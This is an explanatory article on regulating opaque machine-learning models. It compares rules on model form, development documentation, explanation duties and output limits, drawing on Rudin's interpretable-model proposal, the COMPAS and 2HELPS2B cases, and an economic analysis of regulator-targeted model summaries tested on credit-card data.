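# Regulating opaque machine-learning models through rules on how they are built

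## What makes a model opaque, and where a rule can apply

Machine learning produces decision rules from examples, so a programmer does not have to write them by hand. The programmer gives a computer many past cases with their results, and a training procedure searches for a calculation that would have got those results right. The finished calculation is called a model. Lenders use models to decide whom to refuse, hospitals use them to read X-rays, and chatbots run on very large ones.

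Many machine-learning models are opaque, meaning that people cannot follow how they turn inputs into outputs. A model is a black box if it is too complicated for a person to follow or if its owner keeps it secret. Lawmakers can limit the kinds of model allowed, regulate how developers build them, require explanations, or check only the results. Which response makes sense depends largely on why the model is opaque.

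### How training produces a model

A lender might have records of 50,000 past loans (all figures for this lender are illustrative). The records are tabular data, laid out like a spreadsheet with one row per loan, a named column for each fact about the borrower, and a last column showing whether the borrower repaid. The lender's staff choose a form of model, and a computer then adjusts the model's details until its predictions match the last column as closely as that form allows. Models that share a form make up a model class, such as linear models or deep neural networks.

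Suppose the staff choose a scoring table. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, describes such a table as a linear model with few terms and whole-number weights, which in practice means a short list of points to add up. People wrote these tables by hand long before machine learning, and Rudin traces them back to a criminological model of 1928. A computer can now choose the lines and the points. One way is to minimise the share of past cases the model gets wrong plus a penalty for every line in the table. With a penalty of 0.01, an extra line earns its place only if it cuts the error rate by at least one percentage point. The lender's table might come out like this:

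| Fact about the applicant | Points |
|---|---|
| Missed payments in the past two years | none 30; one 15; two or more 0 |
| Debt payments as a share of income | under 20%: 25; 20–40%: 15; over 40%: 0 |
| Time in current job | under 1 year 5; 1–5 years 10; over 5 years 20 |
| Length of credit history | under 2 years 5; 2–7 years 15; over 7 years 25 |
| **Approve at** | **60 or more** |

Anyone who can add can run this model. An applicant with one missed payment, debt payments at 35% of income, eight months in their current job and five years of credit history scores 15 + 15 + 5 + 15 = 50, and the lender refuses the application.

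The staff might have chosen boosted trees instead. A decision tree sorts a case through a series of yes-or-no questions until the case reaches a leaf, which holds a number. One small tree is as easy to read as the table. Chen and Guestrin (2016), in *XGBoost*, describe a popular program that builds trees in sequence, each time adding the tree that most reduces the error left over from the trees before it. The prediction is the sum of what all K trees return:

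ŷ = f₁(x) + f₂(x) + … + f_K(x)

The method works well enough that 17 of the 29 winning entries published on the competition site Kaggle's blog in 2015 used it. But if the lender's model has 800 trees, each applicant's score is the sum of 800 numbers, and time in the job may figure in 300 of the trees, combined with different facts in each. A person can check any one tree, but nobody can work out in their head how the sum changes when time in the job goes from eight months to thirteen.

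A neural network is even harder to understand. It passes numbers from the input through one or more hidden layers to the output. Each unit in a layer multiplies the incoming numbers by weights, combines them and passes the result on. Training adjusts the weights to bring the final output closer to the right answer. The trees use named columns, but the numbers in a hidden layer need not correspond to anything people have a word for. *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022) says that models weigh billions of relations, or trillions in some of the largest models.

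Size is only part of what makes a model opaque. In *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (2018), the legal scholar Andrew Selbst and the information scientist Solon Barocas treat a model as minimally understandable if a person can work out in their head what it would do with a given input. They identify four properties that make this easier: the output changes at a steady rate as an input changes, it always moves in the same direction, it makes no sudden jumps, and the inputs are few. They cite a real credit-scoring system from around 1980 that had none of these properties. Applicants who had lived at the same address for less than six months got 39 points. Those who had stayed between six months and about a year and a half got 30. The score then fell to 27, and it didn't return to 39 until they had stayed seven and a half years. A person can still follow that one rule, but nobody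 could follow a few hundred such rules that all depended on each other.

### Complexity, secrecy and lack of expertise

Complexity can make a model opaque even when its owner hides nothing. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) notes that even full access to the weights of a large deep-learning system may not reveal what led to a particular output.

Secrecy is a different obstacle. Selbst and Barocas, who adapt a classification by the sociologist Jenna Burrell, point out that firms withheld the basis of their decisions long before machine learning. Some want to protect a trade secret, and others fear that applicants who know the formula will game it. The standard example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. It draws on more than 130 factors, and defendants cannot inspect it. Yet experts designed it by hand, and Rudin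 writes that its documentation suggests it would count as an interpretable model if the company published it.

Lack of expertise also makes models opaque. A company can publish its source code, but most of the people affected will not understand it, because reading code takes training. Opacity therefore depends partly on who is looking, and *Deep opacity in AI* (Müller, 2025) treats it as a relation between a system and a person. A bank may tell a rejected credit-card applicant only that "the system has decided", even though its analysts could find out why. In other cases, the analysts cannot find out either.

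These kinds of opacity may feel identical to the person affected by a decision. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, observes that complexity and secrecy differ in law but have a similar effect, since both keep people from seeing the reasons. The difference matters a great deal to anyone drafting a rule. A rule on the form of a model addresses complexity but not secrecy, because even a four-line scoring table is opaque if it is kept secret. Such a rule helps somewhat with expertise, since adding up points takes less schooling than reading code. A disclosure rule would make all 800 of the lender's trees public but leave them as hard to follow as before.

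A model can be simple, public and readable, and still rest on a relationship that makes no sense to anyone. Selbst and Barocas call such a model nonintuitive, and quote the law professor Paul Ohm's example of an imagined marketer who knows which shoes to advertise to people from the fruit they eat at breakfast. Limiting the form of a model would not prevent this problem. A lawmaker who objected to it would also have to restrict the inputs or demand some justification for using them.

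### Interpretable models and post-hoc explanations

There are two technical answers to complexity, and much of the policy dispute is about which of them the law should favour.

The first is to avoid the problem by building an interpretable model, one constrained in form so that people can follow its actual calculation. The scoring table is an example. Rudin insists that no single definition of interpretability will serve every field, though for tabular data a small number of terms is often a good measure, because people can keep only a few things in mind at once. A model's class does not settle whether it is interpretable. Linear models are the textbook example of readable models, but *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) notes that nobody can be expected to grasp a prediction to which hundreds or thousands of inputs contribute, even when every weight is shown. This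 is one reason it is hard to write a law that lists permitted model classes.

The other answer is to leave the black box as it is and add a post-hoc explanation, a simplified account of the model produced by a separate method after training. Lundberg and Lee (2017) write in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that a simple model is its own best explanation, while a complex one needs a second, simpler model to approximate it.

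Two tools of this kind are in common use. LIME, developed by Ribeiro and colleagues, makes many altered copies of a single case, runs the black box on each, and fits a small linear model to the predictions, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original. The user gets a short list of facts about the case, each with a weight. In their medical example, sneezing and headache count towards a prediction of flu, and the absence of fatigue counts against it. The list describes the black box's behaviour only for cases close to that patient's.

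SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee, starts from the model's average prediction and divides the gap between that average and the prediction for this case among the inputs. If φ₀ is the average and φᵢ the contribution of input i, then

f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_M

and the parts add up to the prediction. An input's effect can depend on which other inputs the calculation has already taken into account, so SHAP averages over every possible order of adding them, or in practice estimates that average. Suppose the lender's trees put the average applicant's risk of default at 6% and our applicant's at 14%. SHAP might attribute 4 percentage points of the difference to the missed payment, 2 to the debt, 2 to the short time in the job, minus 1 to the credit history and 1 to all the other columns together. The applicant would then have a list of amounts, but still no rule that she could apply to a different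 set of facts.

### Four kinds of rule and one refused loan

Four kinds of rule can apply to a machine-learning model. A model-class restriction forbids or permits models according to their form. A development-process requirement governs how a developer designs, trains, checks or documents a model before use. Strictly, a model-class restriction is one kind of development-process requirement, since developers choose the form while building the model, but its consequences differ enough to treat it separately. An explanation duty requires someone to give a person or a regulator reasons for a decision or a description of the model. An output rule applies to a model's measured results, such as error rates, harm or disparities between groups.

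Suppose the lender runs its 800 trees on 300 columns of data and refuses anyone whose predicted risk of default exceeds 10%. Our applicant's predicted risk is 14%, so the lender refuses the application.

**A model-class restriction.** The law allows consumer lenders to use only scoring tables of ten lines or fewer. (Rudin's own proposal is narrower and would bar a black box only where an interpretable model performs as well.) The lender has to replace its trees with something like the table above. If it publishes the table, the applicant can see that she scored 50 and needed 60. She can also see that another four months in her job would add only 5 points, while getting her debt payments below 20% of income would add the 10 she needs. But publication is a separate obligation, and without it she knows no more than she did under the trees. Once the regulator has the table, it can read it in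 a minute and object to a line it dislikes, such as points for a postcode. It cannot tell from the table how often the lender turns away people who would have repaid, or whether refusals fall more heavily on one group. Selbst and Barocas consider trying to infer the latter from the rules alone little better than guesswork.

**A development-process requirement.** Under this rule, the lender may keep its trees but must also keep a file recording where the 50,000 loan records came from, which columns the staff left out and why, what simpler models they tried, and how they tested the result. From the file, the regulator might learn that the staff also trained a scoring table, that it misclassified 9.0% of the test loans against 8.6% for the trees, and that they chose the trees because of that difference. The regulator could not have learned this by inspecting the finished model. Selbst and Barocas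 argue for documentation for this reason, since a description of a model shows what its rules are, but judging whether the rules are justified often requires knowing how they came about. The applicant learns nothing about her own case unless the law lets her see the file, and even then she may not learn much.

American credit law has long contained **a duty to explain**. As Selbst and Barocas described it in 2018, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, required a lender to state the specific principal reasons for a refusal. Saying that the applicant had failed to reach a qualifying score was not enough. But the official commentary advised that more than four reasons were unlikely to help, and lenders did not have to say how or why a factor had counted against someone. Our lender could therefore keep its trees, run SHAP, and send a letter citing delinquent credit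 obligations, excessive obligations in relation to income, and length of employment, all phrased much like the reasons on the regulation's sample form. The applicant would learn three things that hurt her, but not whether fixing any one of them would have changed the decision. She could learn something of that sort from a counterfactual explanation, for instance that she would have qualified with $1,000 less debt.

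The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation suggests another version of the duty by requiring "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. That is a description of how the model works in general, which is much harder to supply for 800 trees than a list of reasons. A regulator cannot tell from one refusal letter how often the lender refuses people of one sex or race compared with another. The applicant has only her own letter, so she cannot spot discrimination either.

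Under an **output rule**, the lender may use any model and need not explain it, but must measure what the model does and stay within set limits. Suppose the lender reports that it refuses 24% of women and 17% of men. The regulator now knows about the gap, which the letters could not show, and can order the lender to justify or close it. The regulator still does not know which of the 300 columns produce the gap. The error figures are also incomplete, because the lender never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid. The applicant learns, at most, whether her lender passed or failed.

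A legislature can combine these rules, and a rule aimed at one point can change what happens at another. Selbst and Barocas report that American lenders had for decades used a small set of inputs and fairly simple methods. Many also constrained their models so that increasing any one input could move the score in only one direction, which let them generate the reasons for a refusal automatically. Selbst and Barocas think the credit statutes were the likely cause. The statutes had not prescribed a form of model, but the duty to give reasons had narrowed lenders' choice.

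## The case for banning black boxes where an interpretable model does as well

The American credit statutes pushed lenders towards simple models without mentioning them. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, wants lawmakers to regulate the choice of model directly. In a written statement to US senators, *Transparency, Explainability, Intellectual Property, & Copyright*, she proposed that regulators allow no black box for decisions that deeply affect a person's life "unless no equally accurate interpretable model can be constructed for this task".

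The rule covers only tabular data, and only outcomes that nobody can know at the time of the decision, such as whether a prisoner will commit a crime after release. Rudin contrasts these with problems on raw data such as images, speech and text, where complex models do much better and the right answer is usually certain. For example, a picture either contains a chair or doesn't. The rule would not cover a chatbot or a network that reads X-rays, although Rudin thinks developers can often build interpretable networks for images too.

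For tabular data, Rudin would make interpretable models the default in at least decisions about bail and parole, home-purchase loans, and a "multitude" of healthcare matters. She would make exceptions for models that are 100% accurate and for cases where people can easily check the result.

In principle, the ban sacrifices no accuracy, because it allows a black box wherever one is more accurate. Rudin expects such cases to be rare because she holds that simple models match complex ones on this kind of data. Her evidence includes a 2018 lending contest sponsored by the credit-scoring company FICO. But if the two kinds of model are equally accurate, a ban needs a justification other than accuracy, and she offers several.

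### What a readable model adds

An interpretable model is its own faithful explanation. Rudin argues that an explanation matching a black box in every case would be equivalent to the black box, so nobody would need the original. A simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong about one person in ten, and nobody can tell which one. A scoring table avoids this problem because it shows the applicant the same points the lender added up. The argument is strongest against explanations of a whole model. A narrower statement, such as "you would have qualified with $1,000 less debt", can be exactly true of a black box. Rudin's main objection to such statements is that the lender can't know which change would be easiest for the applicant.

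Her next argument is that people can find errors in a model they can read. COMPAS, the secret rearrest score, takes its inputs from a long questionnaire. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, recount the case of Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner who was denied parole after a mistake on his form. He noticed the wrong entry only afterwards, and he couldn't get the decision changed because, without the formula, he had no way to show that the entry had affected his score.

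The more inputs a model has, the more likely it is that at least one was entered wrongly. If staff get 1% of entries wrong, the chance of at least one mistake among 130 entries is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%. Rudin used a figure of this kind against COMPAS. Its owner, equivant, objected in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that most of the questionnaire's 137 items record a person's needs and never enter the risk score. In *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) accepted that the violence score uses at most 26 of them. With 26 inputs, the chance of a mistake is about 23%, compared with about 4% for a table with four inputs.

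A short, public score can still go wrong. In California, someone entering data for a very simple score mistakenly recorded a defendant's criminal history as much lower than it was. The court released him, and he murdered a bystander before his trial. Nobody caught the error in time, although anyone could have checked the sum.

COMPAS is also an awkward example for a rule about the form of models, because its problem is secrecy more than complexity. An order to disclose the formula would have served Rodríguez as well as a ban. A statute that only limited complexity would not cover COMPAS unless it also counted secret models as black boxes.

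Secrecy can hide mistaken beliefs about a model as well as errors in its data. The COMPAS user guide gives an equation in which the violence score falls in a straight line with age. Outsiders could not look up the actual formula, so Rudin, Wang and Coker plotted real scores from Broward County, Florida. On their assumptions, the lowest scores at each age should have formed a straight line, but they formed a bent one. The company replied that the guide contained a "clearly informal description" and was never a technical document. The news organisation ProPublica had assumed the straight line in part of its well-known analysis accusing COMPAS of racial bias, and Rudin and her co-authors think the assumption invalidates that part.

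Rudin also wants responsibility to stay with the person making the decision. She told the senators that doctors with an interpretable model remain responsible for their own patients and don't have to trust a calculation they can't follow. A black box makes this hard for judges. COMPAS doesn't use the current charge, so a Broward County defendant accused of kidnapping, with no prior record, got the lowest possible score, 1. The judge has to weigh the seriousness of the charge separately, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this.

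Even a judge who knows that a risk score leaves out a relevant fact has trouble adjusting for it. Suppose the defendant has just joined a drug treatment programme. Rudin and colleagues point out that a judge who can't see how many points the score gives for age or past crimes has no scale on which to weigh the programme. The judge can then ignore the score, or follow it and treat an advisory number as binding. A readable score would remove that obstacle, but the argument leaves open whether judges and doctors would then use their own judgement or just read off the total.

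Rudin argues that sellers have little reason to offer readable models, even when these are just as accurate and easier to correct, so buyers may not get them without a law. Her group's program CORELS produced a rule list for Broward County that predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three. She reports that it is about as accurate as COMPAS. A company would struggle to charge for a rule list that a judge could memorise. A short secret formula is also easy to reverse-engineer, which gives its owner a reason to make it longer. The company also loses nothing when a wrong score keeps someone in prison longer.

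Rudin sees policy as the only way around this problem. She suggests paying developers a lump sum for an interpretable model and then releasing it to the public. The R Street Institute's *When it comes to criminal justice AI, we need transparency and accountability* describes Levey and Hagemann's opposing argument that forced transparency undermines trade secrets and competition. Rudin partly agrees, accepting that too broad a mandate could drive companies out of areas where machine learning would do some good.

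### One patient's seizure score

The model Rudin showed the senators comes from intensive care. Critically ill patients can have seizures with no outward sign, and doctors look for them with an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity. Monitoring every patient for days is expensive. In *Association of an Electroencephalography-Based Risk Score With Seizure Probability in Hospitalized Patients*, Struck, Ustun and colleagues (2017) used 5,427 recordings from three hospitals to build a seizure-risk score called 2HELPS2B. An algorithm chose up to six items and assigned each a small whole number of points.

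A hypothetical patient had a seizure ten years ago. Her EEG shows sharp waves repeating about once a second on the left side of her brain, and a few isolated spikes.

| Finding | Points available | This patient |
|---|---|---|
| Brief bursts of rhythmic discharges | 2 | 0 |
| Repeating discharges or slow waves on one side, or independent repeating discharges on both | 1 | 1 |
| Any earlier seizure | 1 | 1 |
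| Isolated spikes or sharp waves | 1 | 1 |
| A repeating pattern faster than two per second | 1 | 0 |
| Extra fast, sharp or rhythmic activity on top of a repeating pattern | 1 | 0 |
| **Total** | **7** | **3** |

The doctor then looks up the total:

| Score | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 or 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of seizure | 5% | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% | over 95% |

These percentages follow the curve 1 / (1 + e^(3 − s)), where s is the score, but clinicians don't need the formula to use the table. Our patient's risk is 50%. In *Assessment of the Validity of the 2HELPS2B Score*, Struck, Tabaeizadeh Fesharaki and colleagues (2020) tested the table on 2,111 new patients, and 55% of those who scored 3 had a seizure. They recommend at least 24 hours of monitoring for anyone who scores 2 or more.

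Suppose a nurse discovers that the old seizure belongs in another patient's file. The doctor subtracts one point, and the risk drops from 50% to 27%, but the patient still needs her 24 hours. The doctor has found out in a few seconds how much the error mattered and whether it changes the decision, which Rodríguez could not find out about his parole.

The score is simple partly because a trained reader has already done the hard work of turning the brain waves into yes-or-no answers. Those answers make the problem tabular. A neural network that predicted seizures directly from the EEG signal would be working on raw data, so Rudin's rule would not apply to it.

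### What counts as equally accurate

Rudin told the senators that 2HELPS2B is as accurate as any black box anyone could build from the same patient data. In the 2017 study, however, Struck and colleagues found that a logistic regression, a standard statistical model, scored slightly higher when they let it use 21 variables and fractional weights. They measured accuracy by the chance that a model ranks a patient who had a seizure above one who didn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The logistic regression scored 0.837 and 2HELPS2B scored 0.819, though the margins of error overlap. The regression was also slightly better calibrated, meaning that its predicted risks were closer to the actual risks, with an average error of 2.0% against 2.7%.

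A doctor might well prefer the six-item score anyway, which seems sensible. But Rudin's condition is that the models be equally accurate, and she sets no margin of difference. If "equally" means exactly, a gain in the third decimal place would be enough to permit a black box, and a motivated seller can usually find such a gain.

A legislature could instead treat two models as equal unless a test shows a difference too big to be luck, but the verdict would then depend on the size of the test. The earlier lender's scoring table misclassified 9.0% of test loans, against 8.6% for its trees. On 5,000 test loans, that is 450 mistakes against 430, a gap that chance could easily explain. On 500,000 loans, it is 45,000 against 43,000, which is too big a gap to be chance. Each side would therefore argue for the test size that suited it. A fixed margin, say half a percentage point, would avoid this,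 but somebody has to choose the number, and half a point means something different in lending than in intensive care.

The choice of measure can also reverse the result. Struck and colleagues fitted a second logistic regression under the same limits as 2HELPS2B. It was slightly better at ranking patients (0.821 against 0.819) but much worse on calibration, with an error of 8.9% against 2.7%. A statute that mentioned only "accuracy" would leave the parties to dispute which measure counted. It would also have to specify whose data to use, because a model with 130 inputs may be more accurate than an interpretable one on clean research data but less accurate in an office where staff mistype one entry in a hundred.

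### Who has to prove it, and to whom

Rudin has worded her rule in two ways, and the difference matters. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, she would forbid a black box when an interpretable model with the same performance exists, and she adds that selling one then could count as false advertising. Under this wording, a complaint would naturally begin with someone producing the interpretable model. A regulator might be able to do that, but a borrower who was refused a loan has neither the lender's 50,000 loan records nor a team of analysts. Rudin's own group could build an interpretable alternative to COMPAS because the Florida data were public.

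Rudin says that the burden should fall on the organisations that produce black boxes. The wording she gave the senators fits that better, because it makes a black box illegal unless no equally accurate interpretable model can be built. But the lender would then have to prove that no such model is possible. The most it can show is that its staff tried and failed to build one, and they may have failed for lack of skill. Rudin says that many organisations have no analysts trained to build interpretable models.

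Companies that report finding no interpretable model may not have tried very hard. Rudin complains that academic authors put more effort into tuning their own method than the baselines they compare it with, because journals like to publish improvements. A company with a black box to sell has a stronger motive to do the same. Even an honest search can go out of date. Rudin told the senators that researchers had been using one set of loan data since 2018, but only recently had new algorithms produced models from it that were as accurate as deep learning and small enough for an index card. A lender that looked for such a model in 2018 could have reported in good faith that it had found none. A workable law would need to set the date on which the search is judged and how often the lender must repeat it.

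A developer can partly prove that no interpretable model would do as well as a black box. CORELS finds the rule list with the lowest combined penalty for errors and length, and proves that no other rule list does better on the training data. This took less than a minute on the Broward County data. The proof doesn't cover scoring tables, other interpretable forms or performance on future cases, but it suggests a way to write the rule. The statute could require developers to run a published list of methods, with a minimum effort for each, and accept failure on all of them as sufficient proof. An inspector could check that a developer had done this. Somebody would have to keep the list current, and a developer could lawfully use a black box even if a method missing from the list would have done just as well.

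Rudin doesn't tell the senators who should decide these disputes. Elsewhere in the statement, she suggests that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which already tests face-recognition programs, should test other algorithms too. A public agency could reasonably settle the disputes by testing models on cases that neither side had seen, provided it could get the data.

Courts are the obvious alternative, but their record is mixed. *The Right to a Glass Box*, by Duke law professor Brandon Garrett and Rudin (2024), describes a Pennsylvania court that refused to let independent scientists review a DNA program, reasoning that the company could not sell it if it were available for free. New York's highest court accepted similar software even though its developer had taken part in many of the validation studies. By contrast, when a federal judge ordered New York City to disclose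 the code of its own DNA program, experts found serious flaws and the city stopped using it.

Garrett and Rudin offer a version of the rule for criminal justice that answers some of these questions. Judges and legislators start from a strong presumption in favour of interpretable models, which the government can overcome only with something like a compelling state interest. National security might justify keeping parts of a model secret, though independent researchers would still have to vet it. A black box with a "powerful performance advantage" might also qualify if the government could meet a high burden in showing why an interpretable model wouldn't do, but Garrett and Rudin don't say how big the advantage has to be. Their rule is stricter than the Senate version, under which any real gain in accuracy would be enough. It is also broader, since it covers face recognition and DNA analysis,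 whose inputs aren't tables of data.

Rudin's fallback proposal avoids most of the difficulty by requiring anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods were on the same task. The lender would publish the table's 9.0% beside the 800-tree model's 8.6%, and the regulator, the press and rival lenders could ask whether the 0.4-point difference justified the more opaque model. Nobody would have to prove that no interpretable model could do as well, or define "equal". The lender could still tune the table badly, and the only penalty Rudin mentions is criticism. But the duty would produce the comparisons a legislature needs to set a sensible margin for a ban, so it is a better first step than the ban itself.

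### Legislation up to 2026

In 2024, Garrett and Rudin knew of no bill in the United States that would require interpretable models in criminal investigations. They counted ten states that had restricted face recognition, none of which required an interpretable system. Washington State's law, among the most detailed, required agencies to tell defendants before trial that they had used face recognition and to publish reports on the data behind it, but let them use a black box. The Justice in Forensic Algorithms Act, which had not passed Congress, would have stopped companies from invoking trade secrets in criminal cases and required NIST to vet the software, but it would not have required interpretable models.

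According to the Wilson Center for Science and Justice's *Input Regarding AI and Criminal Justice* (2024), federal procurement rules also did not address interpretability, although they barred agencies from using a system unless tests showed that it would deliver its benefits and that its risks were under control. The centre, which Garrett directs, asked for a strong presumption in favour of interpretable models wherever the evidence counts against a defendant. The Regulatory Review's *The Dangers of AI in the Courtroom* (2025) repeated the finding that nobody had introduced a statute of this kind.

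By March 2026 Garrett was putting more weight on the Constitution. In Duke Law's *How to Protect Due Process Rights in the Age of AI* (2026), he argues that the Due Process Clause already entitles people to notice of the case against them, and that a black box does not provide it. He gives the example of Francisco Arteaga, whom police arrested for robbery after a face-recognition program matched him to surveillance footage. The New Jersey courts ordered prosecutors to disclose details of the program and its database, but by then Arteaga had spent nearly four years in jail awaiting trial. The order would not have stopped the use of an unreadable model.

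## The case for allowing complex models and regulating their explanations

A regulator could let lenders use any model they like and control only a short description of it. In *Unpacking the Black Box*, Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021, revised July 2023) worked out when this serves a regulator better than requiring simple models, and tested both approaches on American credit-card data. They conclude that limiting complexity usually does more harm than good, except when the regulator and the lender want very different things or a simple model is already close to ideal.

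They have in mind a description of the whole model, given to the regulator. European and American law mostly provides instead for an explanation of a single decision, given to the person it affects.

### A regulator with a partial view

Blattner and colleagues treat this as a delegation problem, which economists call a principal-agent problem. The regulator (the principal) oversees a lender (the agent) that has the technology to build the model but has slightly different aims.

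The lender wants accurate predictions. Let y be 1 for a borrower who repays and 0 for one who defaults, and let f(x) be the model's predicted chance of repayment for a borrower with facts x. The lender tries to make the average of (y − f(x))² as small as possible. The regulator wants accuracy too, but has a further concern. If it dislikes a gap between groups, it tries to minimise

average of (y − f(x))² + λ × (average score of the majority − average score of the minority)

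where λ measures how much it minds the gap. If it worries about recessions instead, it judges the model by how well it predicts in a bad year.

The regulator can't examine the lender's whole model, because the model is too complex or because the lender keeps it secret. The regulator sees only a summary, which Blattner and colleagues define as a linear regression of the model's scores on a few variables. For the lender with 800 trees and 300 columns, the summary might be a starting value and five weights, one for each of five columns, chosen to match the trees' scores as closely as possible. Many different models would produce the same five weights.

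The regulator moves first. It chooses the variables and announces the weights that the summary must show. The lender then trains any model that passes. Its best response is to deliver exactly those weights and leave the rest of its preferred model alone:

f̂(x) = x_S·β + r(x)

Here x_S stands for the summary variables, β for the weights the regulator has set, and r(x) for everything in the lender's preferred model that the summary misses. The regulator fully controls the part built from x_S and β but has no control over r(x). This setup assumes that the summary is accurate and that the lender cannot fake it, which is generous to real explanation tools.

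### When simple models are the better rule

One of the paper's examples is the home-equity line of credit, which lets people borrow against their houses. Blattner and colleagues suppose that having one is a good sign in normal times and a bad sign in a downturn. The lender cares about the average year, so it counts the credit line in an applicant's favour, while the regulator wants it to count against them. The table below gives illustrative numbers for four equally common kinds of applicant, with scores from 0 to 100.

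| Applicant | Lender's ideal | Regulator's ideal | Simple model using past default only | Complex model, summary on past default | Complex model, summary on credit line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No past default, no credit line | 90 | 90 | 85 | 83 | 90 |
| No past default, credit line | 94 | 80 | 85 | 87 | 80 |
| Past default, no credit line | 60 | 60 | 59 | 53 | 60 |
| Past default, credit line | 72 | 58 | 59 | 65 | 58 |
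| **Average squared distance from the regulator's ideal** | **98** | **0** | **13** | **49** | **0** |

If the regulator bans complex models, it can dictate a model that uses only past defaults and leaves out the credit line. The best such model gives a score of 85 to everyone without a default and 59 to everyone with one. Every score is within 5 points of what the regulator wants.

Suppose the regulator allows a complex model instead and checks the average score of people with and without a past default. The lender takes 7 points off every score to meet the required averages, but still favours people with credit lines as much as before. Every score is now 7 points too low, so the regulator would have done better with the ban.

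In the last column, the regulator checks the average scores of people with and without a credit line. The lender must cut the scores of people with credit lines by 14 points, the full amount of the disagreement. The regulator gets its ideal model, including the interaction between the two facts, which a simple model based on one fact could not have captured.

Blattner and colleagues prove a general version. Write f_L for the lender's ideal model and f_R for the regulator's. A complex model with a summary on variables S serves the regulator better than a simple model on variables T exactly when

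min over β of average (f_L(x) − f_R(x) − x_S·β)² < min over β of average (f_R(x) − x_T·β)²

The left side is the part of the disagreement that the summary misses, and the right side is the part of the regulator's ideal that a simple model misses. In the example, the left side is 49 or 0, depending on which summary the regulator asks for, and the right side is 13.

A limit on complexity is therefore the better choice when the disagreement is large and hard to summarise, or when the ideal model is already nearly simple. Rudin's claim that simple models match complex ones on tabular data implies that the right side is close to zero. If her claim is true, a regulator gains almost nothing by allowing complexity. The theorem doesn't refute her, but it shows what she and her opponents would have to measure to settle the matter. It is also a stronger argument against a flat limit, such as a ten-line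 cap on scoring tables, than against her proposal, which lets a lender keep a black box that is more accurate.

In one kind of conflict, simplicity does only harm. A hospital and the company that sells it a screening tool may agree on how a disease works but have different patients in mind. A flexible model can predict well for every type of patient, so the company's best model also suits the hospital. With a simple model, better predictions for some types of patient mean worse predictions for others, and the balance that is best for the company's patients may be wrong for the hospital's. The proof of this assumes plenty of data. With few records, even a flexible model can't predict well for every type of patient.

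### Aiming the summary at the conflict

Most explanation tools try to describe as much of a model's behaviour as they can. In the credit-line example, such a tool would report on past defaults, because they change the lender's average score by 26 points, while the credit line changes it by only 8. But the regulator and the lender agree about past defaults, so a summary of their effect leaves the regulator with an average squared error of 49. A summary of the credit line's effect would leave no error, even though it describes less of the model's behaviour.

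Blattner and colleagues call the first kind of summary agnostic and the second targeted. They prove that the best variables for a summary are the ones that best predict the difference between the two ideal models, f_L − f_R. If the regulator is concerned about a gap between racial groups, these are the variables that best predict a borrower's race, and they may have little to do with repayment. This works even if the lender's model does not use race, but whoever picks the variables needs to know or estimate the race of the people in the data.

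A targeted summary protects the regulator only against the conflict it was designed to detect. If the regulator chose the five variables to detect a racial gap, the lender could still take too much risk in a recession wherever that risk did not show up in those variables. A simple model has an advantage because an examiner can read all of it without knowing in advance what to look for. The principal-agent model omits this advantage because it assumes that the regulator knows its own ideal model from the start.

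### The credit-card test

Blattner and colleagues used about 300,000 credit-bureau files of people who opened a credit card in 2012, training models on four-fifths of the files and testing them on the rest. The models predicted whether a borrower would default within two years, using variables drawn from a set of 518. The economists estimated race from names and addresses because the files did not record it, and they left it out of the scoring models. The complex models were boosted trees. The simple models were linear regressions on five variables, and the summaries also used five variables each.

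The table shows the results if a lender approves everyone whose predicted chance of repayment is at least 85%. The approval gap is the difference between the approval rates of non-minority and minority borrowers.

| Model | Approval gap, percentage points | Average squared prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| Complex, no constraint | 4.55 | 0.0934 |
| Complex, agnostic summary | 0.87 | 0.1025 |
| Complex, targeted summary | 0.04 | 0.1031 |
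| Simple, chosen by the lender | 1.79 | 0.1103 |
| Simple, chosen by the regulator | 1.00 | 0.1142 |

Either summary beat either simple model on both measures, and the targeted one almost closed the gap. (The paper's introduction puts the effect of a simple model at a reduction of only 1.0 percentage point, but its own results show the gap falling *to* 1.0 point when the regulator chooses the model.)

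The two summaries used different facts about borrowers. The agnostic one relied on signs of past trouble, such as the share of accounts on which a borrower had ever been late. The targeted one included the borrower's average credit-card limit, which better reflects who has had access to credit. In the lender's preferred model, a higher limit went with a lower predicted risk of default, and the regulator's weights removed that advantage.

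The unconstrained model accounts for about 28% of the variation in repayment, the model with the targeted summary about 21%, and the lender's simple model about 15%. The constraint therefore gives up more than half of the accuracy that the complex model gained over the simple one. Blattner and colleagues describe this loss as small. It is not trivial, though it may well be worth accepting to close the gap.

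The simple models were also a weak comparison. A logistic regression that used all 518 variables had an error of 0.0955, nearly as good as the trees, so most of the lost accuracy came from cutting the variables to five and little from giving up trees. A conventional commercial credit score, used alone, had an error of 0.1031, well below that of either five-variable model. Nobody could read a regression with 518 terms, so its low error doesn't show that a simple model can match the trees. But a five-variable linear regression is a crude stand-in for the scoring tables and rule lists that Rudin's methods search for, which Blattner and colleagues did not test. They did repeat the exercise with more variables and report the same pattern.

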